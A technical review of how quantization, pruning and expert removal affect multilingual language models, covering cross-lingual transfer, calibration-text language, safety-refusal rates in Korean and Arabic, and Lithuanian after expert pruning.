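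*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on English XNLI examples, then switched off the neurons that were active mainly for one language. Accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese and from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi. The transfer from English does not seem to depend on those neurons.

Most research on large models omits the fine-tuning step, so it can't separate the two losses. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, choosing the parts that mattered least for a given language and use. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.3% to 37.0% in English and from 41.2% to 30.1% on a multilingual version. Accuracy fell more in English in both absolute and relative terms, but nobody knows how much of the model's mathematical ability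 in other languages came from English text.

### Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, from August 2026, is the most recent study to argue that compression damages transfer. It compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of two Gemma 4 models (E2B and E4B) and two Qwen 3.5 models (2B and 4B) in eight languages. The 4-bit versions use NF4, which needs no calibration text, so calibration language can't affect the result. The models answered without first reasoning at length.

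The first test has translated exam questions with ten options each, so guessing gives 10%. One way to look for transfer loss is to check whether English's lead over other languages grows after quantization. The table shows that lead as English accuracy minus accuracy in the other language, in percentage points.

| Language | Gemma 4 E4B, 16-bit | Gemma 4 E4B, 4-bit | Gemma 4 E2B, 16-bit | Gemma 4 E2B, 4-bit | Qwen 3.5 4B, 16-bit | Qwen 3.5 4B, 4-bit |
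|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.9 | 24.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 11.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Hindi | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 7.5 | below guessing | below guessing |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Russian | 7.0 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Swahili | 16.3 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 36.1 | 43.2 |

On Gemma 4 E4B, the English lead over Arabic grew by 7.1 points, while its lead over Hindi barely changed. On the smaller Gemma model, the lead over Arabic shrank by 4.2 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 588 questions per language, so each change has a standard error of up to about 4 points, and most of the changes in the table could be noise.

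A wider gap would not prove a transfer loss, since the model may read Arabic less well. The scores also depend on whether the model gives a valid answer. Before quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% on the Hindi exam, far below guessing, but answered 85% of a set of Hindi commonsense questions correctly. It could evidently read Hindi but often failed to give a valid answer on the exam. The same kind of failure appears in the study's logs for quantized models that scored below 10%.

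The 4-bit models also lost about twice as much in chemistry and physics (7.5 points each) as in law and psychology (about 3.7). The study attributes this to damaged reasoning across languages, but quantization could impair multi-step problem-solving in the same way within one language.

### Did quantization cut Swahili off from English?

The study's central argument rests on a second test, Global PIQA, which has two sets of commonsense questions. Speakers of each language wrote the questions in the native set with their own culture in mind. The translated set has the same questions in every language. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

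After quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B lost 11.65 points on the translated Swahili questions but only 1 point on the native ones. According to *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, the model still had its knowledge of Swahili but could no longer route translated questions to the part of the model that reasons in English. If so, almost all of the drop on translated questions was transfer loss.

The evidence for this is weak. Every score on the translated set is a multiple of 1/103, so the test evidently had 103 questions, and the drop of 11.65 points is a difference of 12 questions. The standard error of the drop is about 6.7 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.8, so a second run could give a different result.

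A bigger problem is that the model was doing no better than guessing even before quantization, when it got 42.7% of the translated Swahili questions right. Afterwards it got 31.1%, clearly worse than guessing. If it had only lost its link to English, it should have guessed and stayed near 50%. The lower score suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

Other results from the same test don't fit the explanation either. For English, the "translated" questions are the originals.

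| Model and language | Native questions, 16-bit → 4-bit | Translated questions, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, Swahili | 74.0 → 73.0 | 42.7 → 31.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, English | 87.0 → 90.0 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, Hindi | 85.0 → 76.0 | 54.4 → 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Swahili | 88.0 → 87.0 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Swahili | 85.0 → 84.0 | 63.1 → 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Japanese | 83.0 → 83.0 | 75.7 → 64.1 |

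In English, Qwen 3.5 4B lost 6.8 points on the translated set and gained 3.0 on the native one. This 9.8-point gap is almost as large as the 10.7-point gap in Swahili, even though English questions need no routing between languages. Hindi showed the reverse pattern. Gemma 4 E4B, which started well above guessing in Swahili, lost about 1 point on each set. The best evidence for the study's explanation is Japanese on Gemma 4 E2B, where the model started with a good score and then answered 12 fewer translated questions correctly but no fewer native ones.

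Across all four models and the seven languages other than English, the average loss was 3.2 points on translated questions and 2.6 on native ones. For English, the average losses were 2.7 and 0.5 points. The gap between translated and native questions was therefore smaller outside English, whereas it should have been larger if quantization mainly damaged the link between languages.

The two sets also differ in difficulty. Two native English speakers wrote the questions for the translated set and added a few that leading models had got wrong (*Global PIQA*, 2025). A better test would translate the native Swahili questions into English and back, or ask the same question in both languages and count how often only the Swahili answer becomes wrong after quantization.

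*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* proposes that routing between languages depends on a few unusually large weights and that NF4 clips them. The paper does not test this idea, and the mechanism is doubtful because NF4 scales each block of weights by the largest one. The largest weight therefore keeps its value almost exactly, while the smaller weights in the block lose precision.

Some indirect evidence supports a milder version of this idea. *Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models for Multilingual Inference* (2024) found that certain large features, active only when a model reads examples of translation, help it translate. The study pruned its models but did not quantize them. Researchers could test the idea by keeping the largest weights and their blocks at 16 bits and checking whether performance recovers more on translated questions than on native ones.

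### Does safety training still work in other languages?

Models probably learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from English examples, so refusing in Korean or Arabic depends partly on that ability carrying over. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, running each request three times. Another language model judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). The table shows the percentages before and after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ.

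| Model | Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9 → 93.4 | 6.9 → 6.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 50.9 → 43.9 | 40.8 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Arabic | 57.1 → 55.8 | 30.3 → 28.9 | 12.4 → 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3 → 78.7 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 15.2 → 6.9 | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 31.9 → 15.3 | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 |
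| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1 → 87.0 | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Korean | 81.3 → 74.5 | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 81.4 → 72.3 | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 |

The share of safe answers fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English on all three models. AWQ, the other 4-bit method, showed the same pattern, but the losses were mostly smaller. Two 8-bit methods that set their activation scales while the model runs changed the Korean and Arabic shares by less than 4 points.

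The largest fall, in Arabic on Llama, mostly reflects a loss of language ability. After quantization, invalid answers rose by 23 points and unsafe answers fell by 6. On Qwen, unsafe answers rose by about 3 points in both Korean and Arabic but hardly changed in English. That looks more like a loss of transferred safety training, although 3 points is only about 10 of the 315 requests.

Excluding the invalid answers roughly separates the two losses. Among Llama's remaining answers, the unsafe share rose from 63% to 75% in Korean, from 40% to 50% in Arabic, and from 16% to 20% in English. For Qwen, it rose from 11% to 15% in Korean and from 12% to 17% in Arabic, but stayed at 13% in English. Gemma's share rose in Korean but not in Arabic.

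These figures suggest that GPTQ weakened safety training itself outside English. But the requests that still got valid answers may not be typical of the whole set, and with AWQ, the unsafe share of Llama's valid Arabic answers fell from 40% to 31%.

To repair the damage from rounding, Al Hakim and colleagues kept the 60% of weights that mattered most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounded the rest with AWQ. This raised Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic from 24.7% to 89.1%. The dense model's share was only 31.9%, so the method must have done more than repair that damage.

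## Does the language of the calibration text decide which languages survive?

Developers usually calibrate Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ with English web text. Calibrating with text in another language can greatly reduce the rise in perplexity that compression causes in that language, especially with methods that also adjust the remaining weights. Task performance improves much less, and many of the gains are no larger than the noise.

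### Two weights, two languages

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its incoming activations, and only the activations depend on the calibration text. Suppose an output has two incoming weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and Wanda has to remove one of them.

| Calibration text | Activation sizes | Scores | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 and 1 | 2.0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
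| Another language | 0.5 and 5 | 0.25 and 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both texts together | 4.03 and 5.10 | 2.02 and 1.02 | 0.2 |

Each score is also the size of the contribution lost when the weight is removed. With English calibration text, Wanda removes the weight of 0.2. English then loses a contribution of only 0.2, but the other language loses 1.0, four times as much as it would have lost if Wanda had removed the weight of 0.5.

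Combining the two texts doesn't change the decision here. The combined activation sizes are √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 for the first channel and √(1² + 5²) = 5.10 for the second. Wanda still removes the weight 0.2, because this causes a loss of 1.0 in the other language, while removing the other weight would cause a loss of 2.0 in English. Calibrating on mixed text favours the choice that does less total damage, but that choice may still be bad for one of the languages.

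The calibration language matters only where it changes which weights are removed. Kurz and colleagues compared the weights that SparseGPT removed from Llama 3 8B when calibrated on German, English or Chinese text. In the first layer's attention query, key and value matrices, the removed weights overlapped by more than 95% across languages. They overlapped less in the matrices that produce the final output of each attention and MLP block. In the attention output matrices, SparseGPT removed noticeably different weights even for different samples of the same language, so some apparent effects of language may come from the sample instead.

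### Perplexity after pruning

Kurz and colleagues pruned Llama 3 and Aya 23 models to 50% sparsity with calibration text in seven languages. For the 8-billion-weight models, they used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens per language. The table shows Llama 3 8B's perplexity after pruning divided by its perplexity before pruning.

| Test language | Wanda, English text | Wanda, same-language text | SparseGPT, English text | SparseGPT, same-language text |
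|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| German | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Arabic | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Swahili | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Calibrating in the test language almost eliminated the gap between languages with SparseGPT, but a clear gap remained with Wanda. With SparseGPT, perplexity in Arabic and Swahili rose by only about 40%, slightly less than in English.

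In Arabic and Swahili, using calibration text in the same language prevented about 80% of the rise in perplexity with SparseGPT and about 45% with Wanda. SparseGPT probably benefits more because it also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the text.

Calibrating SparseGPT on Swahili text instead of English lowered Swahili perplexity from 33.6 to 16.1, with a fairly small rise in English perplexity from 14.9 to 16.4.

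These figures may overstate the benefit for other kinds of text, because the calibration and test passages came from the same web collection, mC4. SparseGPT may have adapted to the style of mC4 pages as well as to the language.

### Did the pruned models do better on tasks?

As Kurz and colleagues conclude, calibrating in the target language does not consistently improve task scores. However, it gave the best score in 58% of comparisons on Llama 3 8B and 46% on Aya 23 8B, compared with about 14% expected by chance with seven calibration languages.

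The results on Llama 3 8B differed sharply between tests. The next table shows how often calibration text in the language being tested gave the best score, including ties.

| Test | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ARC, science questions | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

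The Belebele and MMLU scores don't reliably show what pruning destroyed, because the dense model scored suspiciously low on both. It scored 42.1% on Belebele in English, while one pruned version scored 70.1%. On MMLU, the model pruned with SparseGPT scored highest in all six test languages when the calibration text was Russian. Even in English, it scored 48.2% with Russian calibration text, 38.5% with English text, and 31.4% before pruning. The more likely cause of these gains is a change in how often the model answered in the expected form, as with the Chinese Belebele score that rose after pruning.

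On ARC and HellaSwag, pruning lowered the score in every language. In the languages other than English, SparseGPT with English calibration text lowered scores by an average of 6.1 points, and using text in the matching language recovered 1.9 of them. With Wanda, matching text was better by only 0.3 points. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 to 3 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but with SparseGPT matching text scored higher in eight of nine comparisons. The benefit is therefore probably real but modest. Matching text recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy, but avoided between half and four fifths of the rise in perplexity.

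Matching the calibration text to the test language helped even less with factual recall. On MKQA, in which the model answers questions without a passage to consult, the dense model had an F1 score of 27.4 in Spanish. Pruning with SparseGPT lowered this to 13.2 with either English or Spanish calibration text. In German, the score fell from 27.0 to 8.6 with English text and to 10.3 with German text. Matching the language helped most in Arabic, where the score fell from 9.1 to 3.9 with Arabic text and to 0.4 with English text.

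Kurz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the pruned models' activations. They ran the same 900 Belebele questions through the model in six languages and averaged its activations for each language. The directions in which these averages differ represent language-specific features, and the rest represents features the languages share. Calibrating in the target language reduced the damage to the language-specific part, mostly in the early and final layers, but the damage to the shared part was about the same with every calibration language.

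This fits the results if perplexity depends heavily on language-specific features while knowledge and reasoning depend on features shared across languages. But the experiment does not test whether knowledge and reasoning depend on the shared features. The shared part is what remains after a mathematical separation, and nobody showed that restoring it would bring back the lost answers.

Calibrating on a mixture of languages kept most of the modest gain in task scores that came from calibrating a separate model for each language. On ARC and HellaSwag in languages other than English, models pruned with SparseGPT scored 1.4 points higher with equal shares of all seven languages than with English text alone, compared with a gain of 1.9 points for the separately calibrated models. Scores in English fell by less than a point. The mixture also did well on Belebele, but a half-English, half-Russian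 text did badly there, and Kurz and colleagues found no rule for predicting which combinations would work.

### Eight calibration texts for quantization

Chimoto and colleagues tested whether the calibration language has a similar effect on quantization. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using eight different calibration texts. Within each method, all the texts were the same length. One was in English, and four were machine translations of it into French, Chinese, Swahili and isiXhosa, a South African language. The other three were mixtures of web text in many languages.

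The table shows Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, averaged over English, French, Chinese and seven African languages.

| Calibration text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.62 | 14.88 |
| French | 21.18 | 15.00 |
| Chinese | 21.34 | 14.81 |
| Swahili | 24.88 | 14.74 |
| isiXhosa | 19.85 | 14.53 |
| Random multilingual sample | 19.47 | 14.73 |
| 112 languages, sampled evenly | 19.32 | 14.64 |
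| The ten test languages, in equal shares | 18.10 | 14.71 |

With GPTQ, replacing the English calibration text with the ten-language mixture lowered average perplexity by 3.52. With AWQ, the best mixture lowered it by only 0.24, from 14.88 to 14.64, and isiXhosa text alone lowered it slightly more.

The GPTQ average depends heavily on isiXhosa, which started at a perplexity of 89.3 and accounts for a third of the improvement. But perplexity fell in all ten languages. It fell by 27% in Sesotho, 25% in Hausa and 17% in Swahili, compared with 7% in French and 1% in English. The languages that did worst with English calibration therefore tended to improve the most.

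Calibrating GPTQ with isiXhosa text instead of English also helped related languages. Perplexity fell from 17.8 to 15.7 in Zulu and from 28.5 to 25.6 in Sesotho, both Bantu languages like isiXhosa.

GPTQ can perform worse than plain rounding when its calibration text is too narrow. Plain 4-bit rounding, which uses no calibration text, had an average perplexity of 19.65. GPTQ did worse with each of the five single-language texts and better with the three mixtures. With English text, it matched plain rounding in English (8.3 for both) but was worse in the other nine languages. This supports Lin and colleagues' suspicion that GPTQ overfits its calibration text.

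AWQ depends less than GPTQ on the language of the calibration text. Chimoto and colleagues found that, in two matrices of Llama's last layer, the same channel had the largest activations with every calibration language, and only the size of those activations changed. AWQ would therefore protect much the same weights whichever language was used. The correlations that GPTQ relies on differed much more between calibration texts.

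The gains were smaller on Qwen. With GPTQ, its average perplexity over the ten languages fell from 18.1 with English text to 17.0 with the ten-language mixture. With AWQ, it fell from 16.9 with English text to 16.7 with the 112-language mixture. In AWQ tests on five languages, no calibration text changed the perplexity of BLOOMZ, a model trained on 46 languages, by more than about 2%, and English text gave the best results in both English and Sesotho.

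For reasons that remain unexplained, the AWQ versions of Llama had lower average perplexity than the dense model's 15.82. In Zulu, the version calibrated on English text scored 10.2, compared with 13.4 for the dense model. Rounding should not improve a model that much, so the team may have tested the two under different conditions. The comparison between calibration texts doesn't depend on the dense score, but the AWQ figures don't show how much damage remained.

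### When another language did worse than English

On Llama, two of the single-language calibration texts gave worse results than English. French text slightly raised AWQ's average perplexity, from 14.88 to 15.00. Swahili text caused larger increases with GPTQ, raising perplexity in all ten languages, including Swahili itself (from 8.7 to 9.6) and Igbo (from 12.7 to 18.8).

Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili text did not produce activations as large as the test articles did, so the quantized model clipped the largest values. This explanation is doubtful because GPTQ, as they used it, rounds only the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The sample may have been faulty instead. Swahili text worked well with GPTQ on Qwen, and replacing part of it with computer code lowered Llama's average from 24.88 to 19.93.

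Other results suggest that GPTQ's scores vary a lot from sample to sample. Chimoto and colleagues expected code and mathematics to help because they contain rare symbols, which expose the method to a wider range of activations. Adding both to the ten-language mixture improved the average slightly, from 18.10 to 17.91, but adding only code worsened it to 20.18, and adding only mathematics worsened it to 19.88. There is no obvious reason why two additions that are harmful separately would help together. The best average, 17.63, came from isiXhosa text with mathematics. The advantage of mixtures over English is fairly convincing because it also appeared on Qwen, but its exact size on Llama is uncertain.

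A bad calibration text affected task scores more clearly than a good one did. The team tested the GPTQ versions of Llama on XNLI (inference), XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a story) and Global MMLU (exam questions), and averaged the scores over four or five languages.

| Calibration text | XNLI | XStoryCloze | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5% | 65.0% | 48.9% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 63.0% | 44.3% |
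| 112 languages | 45.5% | 65.6% | 50.5% |
| Ten languages | 45.5% | 65.8% | 50.2% |
| Standard error of each score, in points | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The largest gain over English calibration text was on Global MMLU, from 48.90% to 50.45%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.5 points, so the 1.55-point gain could easily be chance. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but the published results don't include one. Swahili text lowered the score by 4.6 points, about three times the standard error. Most of that loss came from French, where accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%.

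Chimoto and colleagues also checked whether calibration texts that gave lower perplexity gave higher accuracy. The rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.14 to −0.70 in English, Swahili and Chinese. They are negative, as expected, but with only eight calibration texts even −0.70 could be chance. The connection also seems loose, since Swahili text gave the worst perplexity but the highest XNLI average.

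Kurz and colleagues also tried GPTQ on Llama 3 8B at 4 and 8 bits. As with pruning, calibrating in the target language gave reasonable task scores but not consistently the best ones.

### Norwegian and Malayalam

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, found no significant effect of calibration language on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They quantized it to about 4, 3 and 2 bits in GGUF format, using an "importance matrix", a record of the model's activations on a calibration text that helps the software round the most important weights more accurately. The smallest version was 22.8 gigabytes, down from 131.4.

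The researchers used three versions of the calibration text: a popular English collection, a Norwegian translation of it by GPT-4o, and a version in Malayalam, an Indian language included as an unrelated comparison. They tested each model in English and Norwegian on MixEval, a collection of questions from existing benchmarks. A model could score up to 2,000 points on multiple-choice questions and another 2,000 on free answers.

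Norwegian calibration text did not significantly improve the Norwegian scores at any precision, and Malayalam text did not significantly lower them. The only hint of an effect was in the English free answers at 2 bits, where the models calibrated in Norwegian and Malayalam each differed from the English-calibrated one with a p-value below 0.05. Because Borgersen and Goodwin made 12 such comparisons, they used a threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and neither p-value was below it.

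The test could have missed a gain of 1 or 2 points in Norwegian, because with 2,000 questions and accuracy around 80%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The model also had to answer each multiple-choice question with its first token, so the test could not detect problems in longer answers. The researchers did not test the model in Malayalam, where the effect might have been larger. Still, the study is good evidence that English calibration does not cause a large, avoidable loss in Norwegian on this model.

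### Bengali at 2 and 4 bits

Marie and Fujita used the same kind of quantization on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with an importance matrix computed from 10,000 tokens of English or Bengali web text. They concluded that matching the calibration language helps at 2 bits but hardly matters at 4 bits. Their COMET translation scores support this only for translation into Bengali.

| Direction | Dense | 4 bits, English text | 4 bits, Bengali text | 2 bits, English text | 2 bits, Bengali text |
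|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Bengali | 75.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| Bengali to English | 72.4 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| English to French | 77.7 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| French to English | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |

For translation into Bengali, calibrating with Bengali text instead of English made no difference at 4 bits and raised the score by 3.1 points at 2 bits. That is a tenth of the 30.7 points lost to 2-bit quantization with English text. For translation from Bengali, calibrating with Bengali text raised the score by 1.9 points at 4 bits and lowered it by 0.8 at 2 bits, although Marie and Fujita describe the 2-bit result as a gain in their discussion.

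Changing the source of the English text had effects similar in size to switching to Bengali text. In their main experiments, Marie and Fujita calibrated with English Wikipedia articles instead of general web pages. The 4-bit model scored 68.0 for translation from Bengali into English, 4.1 points more than with English web text and 2.2 more than with Bengali web text. For translation into Bengali at 2 bits, the Wikipedia version scored 46.2. Bengali text still did better, but its lead was 1.8 points over Wikipedia, compared with 3.1 over English web text. The Wikipedia sample was also much larger, so the amount of text may matter as well as its source. Each setting was run only once, so the 2-bit gain from Bengali text is plausible but not well established.

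### Choosing text for its vocabulary

Some researchers choose calibration text by properties other than its language. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) proposes ZipCal, a method that picks passages with a wide vocabulary. It starts with the passage that has the most distinct words, then repeatedly adds whichever passage contributes the most new ones. The idea is that rare words activate parts of the model that a random sample might leave inactive, so the compression method is less likely to treat those parts as unimportant.

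Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average across 11 English test sets when ZipCal selected the calibration text than when it was selected at random. The gain was 0.7 points with Wanda at 25% sparsity, 0.9 with 4-bit GPTQ and 0.6 with 4-bit AWQ. ZipCal performed about as well as COLA, which selects passages using the model's own activations, but took about 11 seconds per data set instead of 40 minutes or more.

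Vocabulary may not be the only reason for the gains, because ZipCal also tends to choose longer passages. When Monaco and colleagues cut every passage to 64 tokens, ZipCal beat COLA by 2.6 points with AWQ but trailed it by 2.9 with Wanda.

The team also calibrated with English, Spanish and Chinese text, and calibrating in the language of the test often did not give the best result. Models did better on Spanish exam questions after calibration with Chinese text, and they often did best on Chinese exam and inference questions after calibration with Spanish text.

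Such mismatches are what we would expect if the calibration language hardly mattered in these experiments. With three languages and no effect, a mismatched language would come first about two times out of three. Wanda at 25% sparsity and 4-bit rounding are fairly mild forms of compression, and Wanda lowered the average English score by less than a point with most calibration texts. With so little damage to prevent, no calibration text could do much better than the others. The results therefore don't show that Chinese text is better for Spanish, or that the calibration language would matter as little at 50% sparsity or 2 bits.

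Monaco and colleagues recommend mixing text from several subjects and languages. Their best average for Llama with Wanda, 64.5, came from a mixture of subjects and was higher than the dense model's 63.4. But that average depends on one implausible result, a score of 76.4 on a set of exam questions where the dense model scored 62.3. If the pruned model had matched the dense one on those questions, its average would have been 63.2, about the same as with text from the best single subject. Mixing languages as well as subjects beat COLA on average in six of eight combinations of model and compression method.

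### When is matching the language worthwhile?

The effect of the calibration language seems to depend mostly on the compression method. It was largest with SparseGPT and GPTQ, the two methods that adjust weights to fit the calibration text, and much smaller with Wanda and AWQ. This contrast appears in both pruning and quantization, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

The evidence that the calibration language matters more at low precision is weaker. The only direct support is the gain in translation into Bengali, and the larger model in the Norwegian test showed no clear benefit even at 2 bits. The idea is still plausible, because the choice of which weights to protect should matter more when weights are rounded to only a few possible values.

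For developers using SparseGPT or GPTQ, a balanced mixture of calibration text that includes their users' languages is a better default than English alone. The mixture usually reduces English performance only slightly, and it avoids relying on a single sample that may work badly, as the Swahili one did. Developers should still test the compressed model on tasks in those languages, because a large improvement in perplexity may restore only a few correct answers.

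## What happens to other languages when whole layers or experts are removed?

Removing an expert or a layer deletes everything it does. If another language depends on that part more than English does, a method that measures importance on English text can easily remove it. Studies from 2026 report results ranging from no clear extra performance loss outside English to an almost total loss, and the calibration text seems to explain much of the difference.

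### How a model chooses its experts

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, a small matrix that gives every expert a score for each token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. A softmax usually turns those scores into gate weights g that add up to 1, and the layer's output is

y = Σ gⱼ × fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is expert j's output for token x and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Qwen3-30B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, and runs 8 of the 128 for each token. It uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time, but the GPU has to hold them all. Removing a quarter of the experts shrinks the model from 61.1 to 46.6 gigabytes.

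The simplest way to choose experts for removal is to count how often the router picks each one on a calibration text. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, found that this can fail badly. When they removed half the experts from a large programming model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, its average score on two coding tests fell from 63.6% to 1.0%. With their own method, REAP, it fell only to 61.9%. REAP gives each expert the score

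Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖

over the calibration tokens that the router sends to expert j, and removes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. An expert that the router rarely picks can still score high if it contributes a lot when it runs. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and goes first.

### Why an expert can look useless in English

Suppose one expert mainly handles Lithuanian word endings. On Lithuanian text, its average gate weight is 0.4 and its output has size 10, for a score of about 4. A few English tokens also reach it, with a gate weight of 0.05 and an output of size 6, for a score of 0.3. If the other experts score around 1, REAP keeps this expert after Lithuanian calibration and removes it after English calibration. Averaging over only the tokens routed to the expert doesn't prevent its removal, because with English calibration all of those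 tokens are English.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, showed that such experts exist and matter. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use, then stopped Qwen3-30B's router from selecting those experts. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics in each language after they blocked that language's exclusive experts in one part of the network.

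| Language | Nothing blocked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Blocking one language's experts lowered accuracy in the other languages by only about a point on average. German had few exclusive experts to block, so its small losses in accuracy are unsurprising. English had many and still lost almost no accuracy, probably because other experts could do the same work.

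*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found a matching pattern, in which languages share experts in the middle layers but use different ones in the early and late layers. The amount of training text may be the cause. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Hebrew and Japanese text activated too few experts in the deep layers, and further pretraining corrected this.

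### Lithuanian after expert pruning

*English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports the most detailed test of expert pruning in a language other than English. Rasymas and Kvedaras used REAP to remove 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer of four models with 26 to 35 billion weights (Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash). The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or half of each, and came from either Wikipedia or the proceedings of the European Parliament, which have the same content in both languages. This produced 48 pruned models.

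Removing a quarter of the experts with English calibration lowered accuracy on the Belebele reading test by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B calibrated on English parliamentary text, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The next table shows averages over the four models and both sources of text. The third column shows how many more points Lithuanian lost than English on Belebele. The last two columns show the relative rise in log perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

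| Calibration text | Experts removed | Extra Lithuanian loss | Rise on English articles | Rise on Lithuanian articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25% | 23.5 | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Lithuanian | 25% | 3.0 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| English | 50% | 30.6 | 17.6% | 134.3% |
| Lithuanian | 50% | 5.1 | 22.1% | 14.0% |

The last columns show the rise in the logarithm of perplexity, so they understate the rise in perplexity itself. Qwen3-30B had a perplexity of 5.7 on the Lithuanian articles before pruning, and a 55.2% rise in its logarithm would take it to about 15.

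At 25% pruning, calibrating on Lithuanian text instead of English recovered about 80% of the lost Lithuanian accuracy. Across both levels of pruning, English comprehension accuracy was 2.5 points higher on average than with English calibration, and never significantly lower. The half-and-half mixture did almost as well in Lithuanian as Lithuanian text alone. Lithuanian needs more tokens per word, so its samples held only about half as much text as the English ones, and the benefit can't have come from more text.

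With half the experts removed, three models lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian even after calibration on Lithuanian text, and Gemma 4 did no better than guessing whichever calibration text was used. Gemma 4 was also the only model whose English performance fell substantially with 25% of the experts removed. It lost 19.7 points in English when calibrated on English Wikipedia.

Pruning also damaged the models' written Lithuanian. When English-calibrated models had 25% of their experts removed, about a third of the words in their finished Lithuanian translations looked Lithuanian but appeared in no reference translation or output from an unpruned model. The share was 6% with Lithuanian calibration. One model wrote "aiščiai" instead of "aiškiai" ("clearly"). With half the experts removed, 59% of the English-calibrated models' translations contained more English words than Lithuanian ones.

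These large differences came from a small number of experts. At 25% pruning, English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90–94% of the same experts. But the experts that English calibration removed had received 20.2% of the router's choices on Lithuanian text, compared with 13.6% on English text. In the last layers, eight experts received 55–72% of the choices in Lithuanian and 19–39% in English. English calibration removed about one to three of those eight Lithuanian experts per layer, depending on the model.

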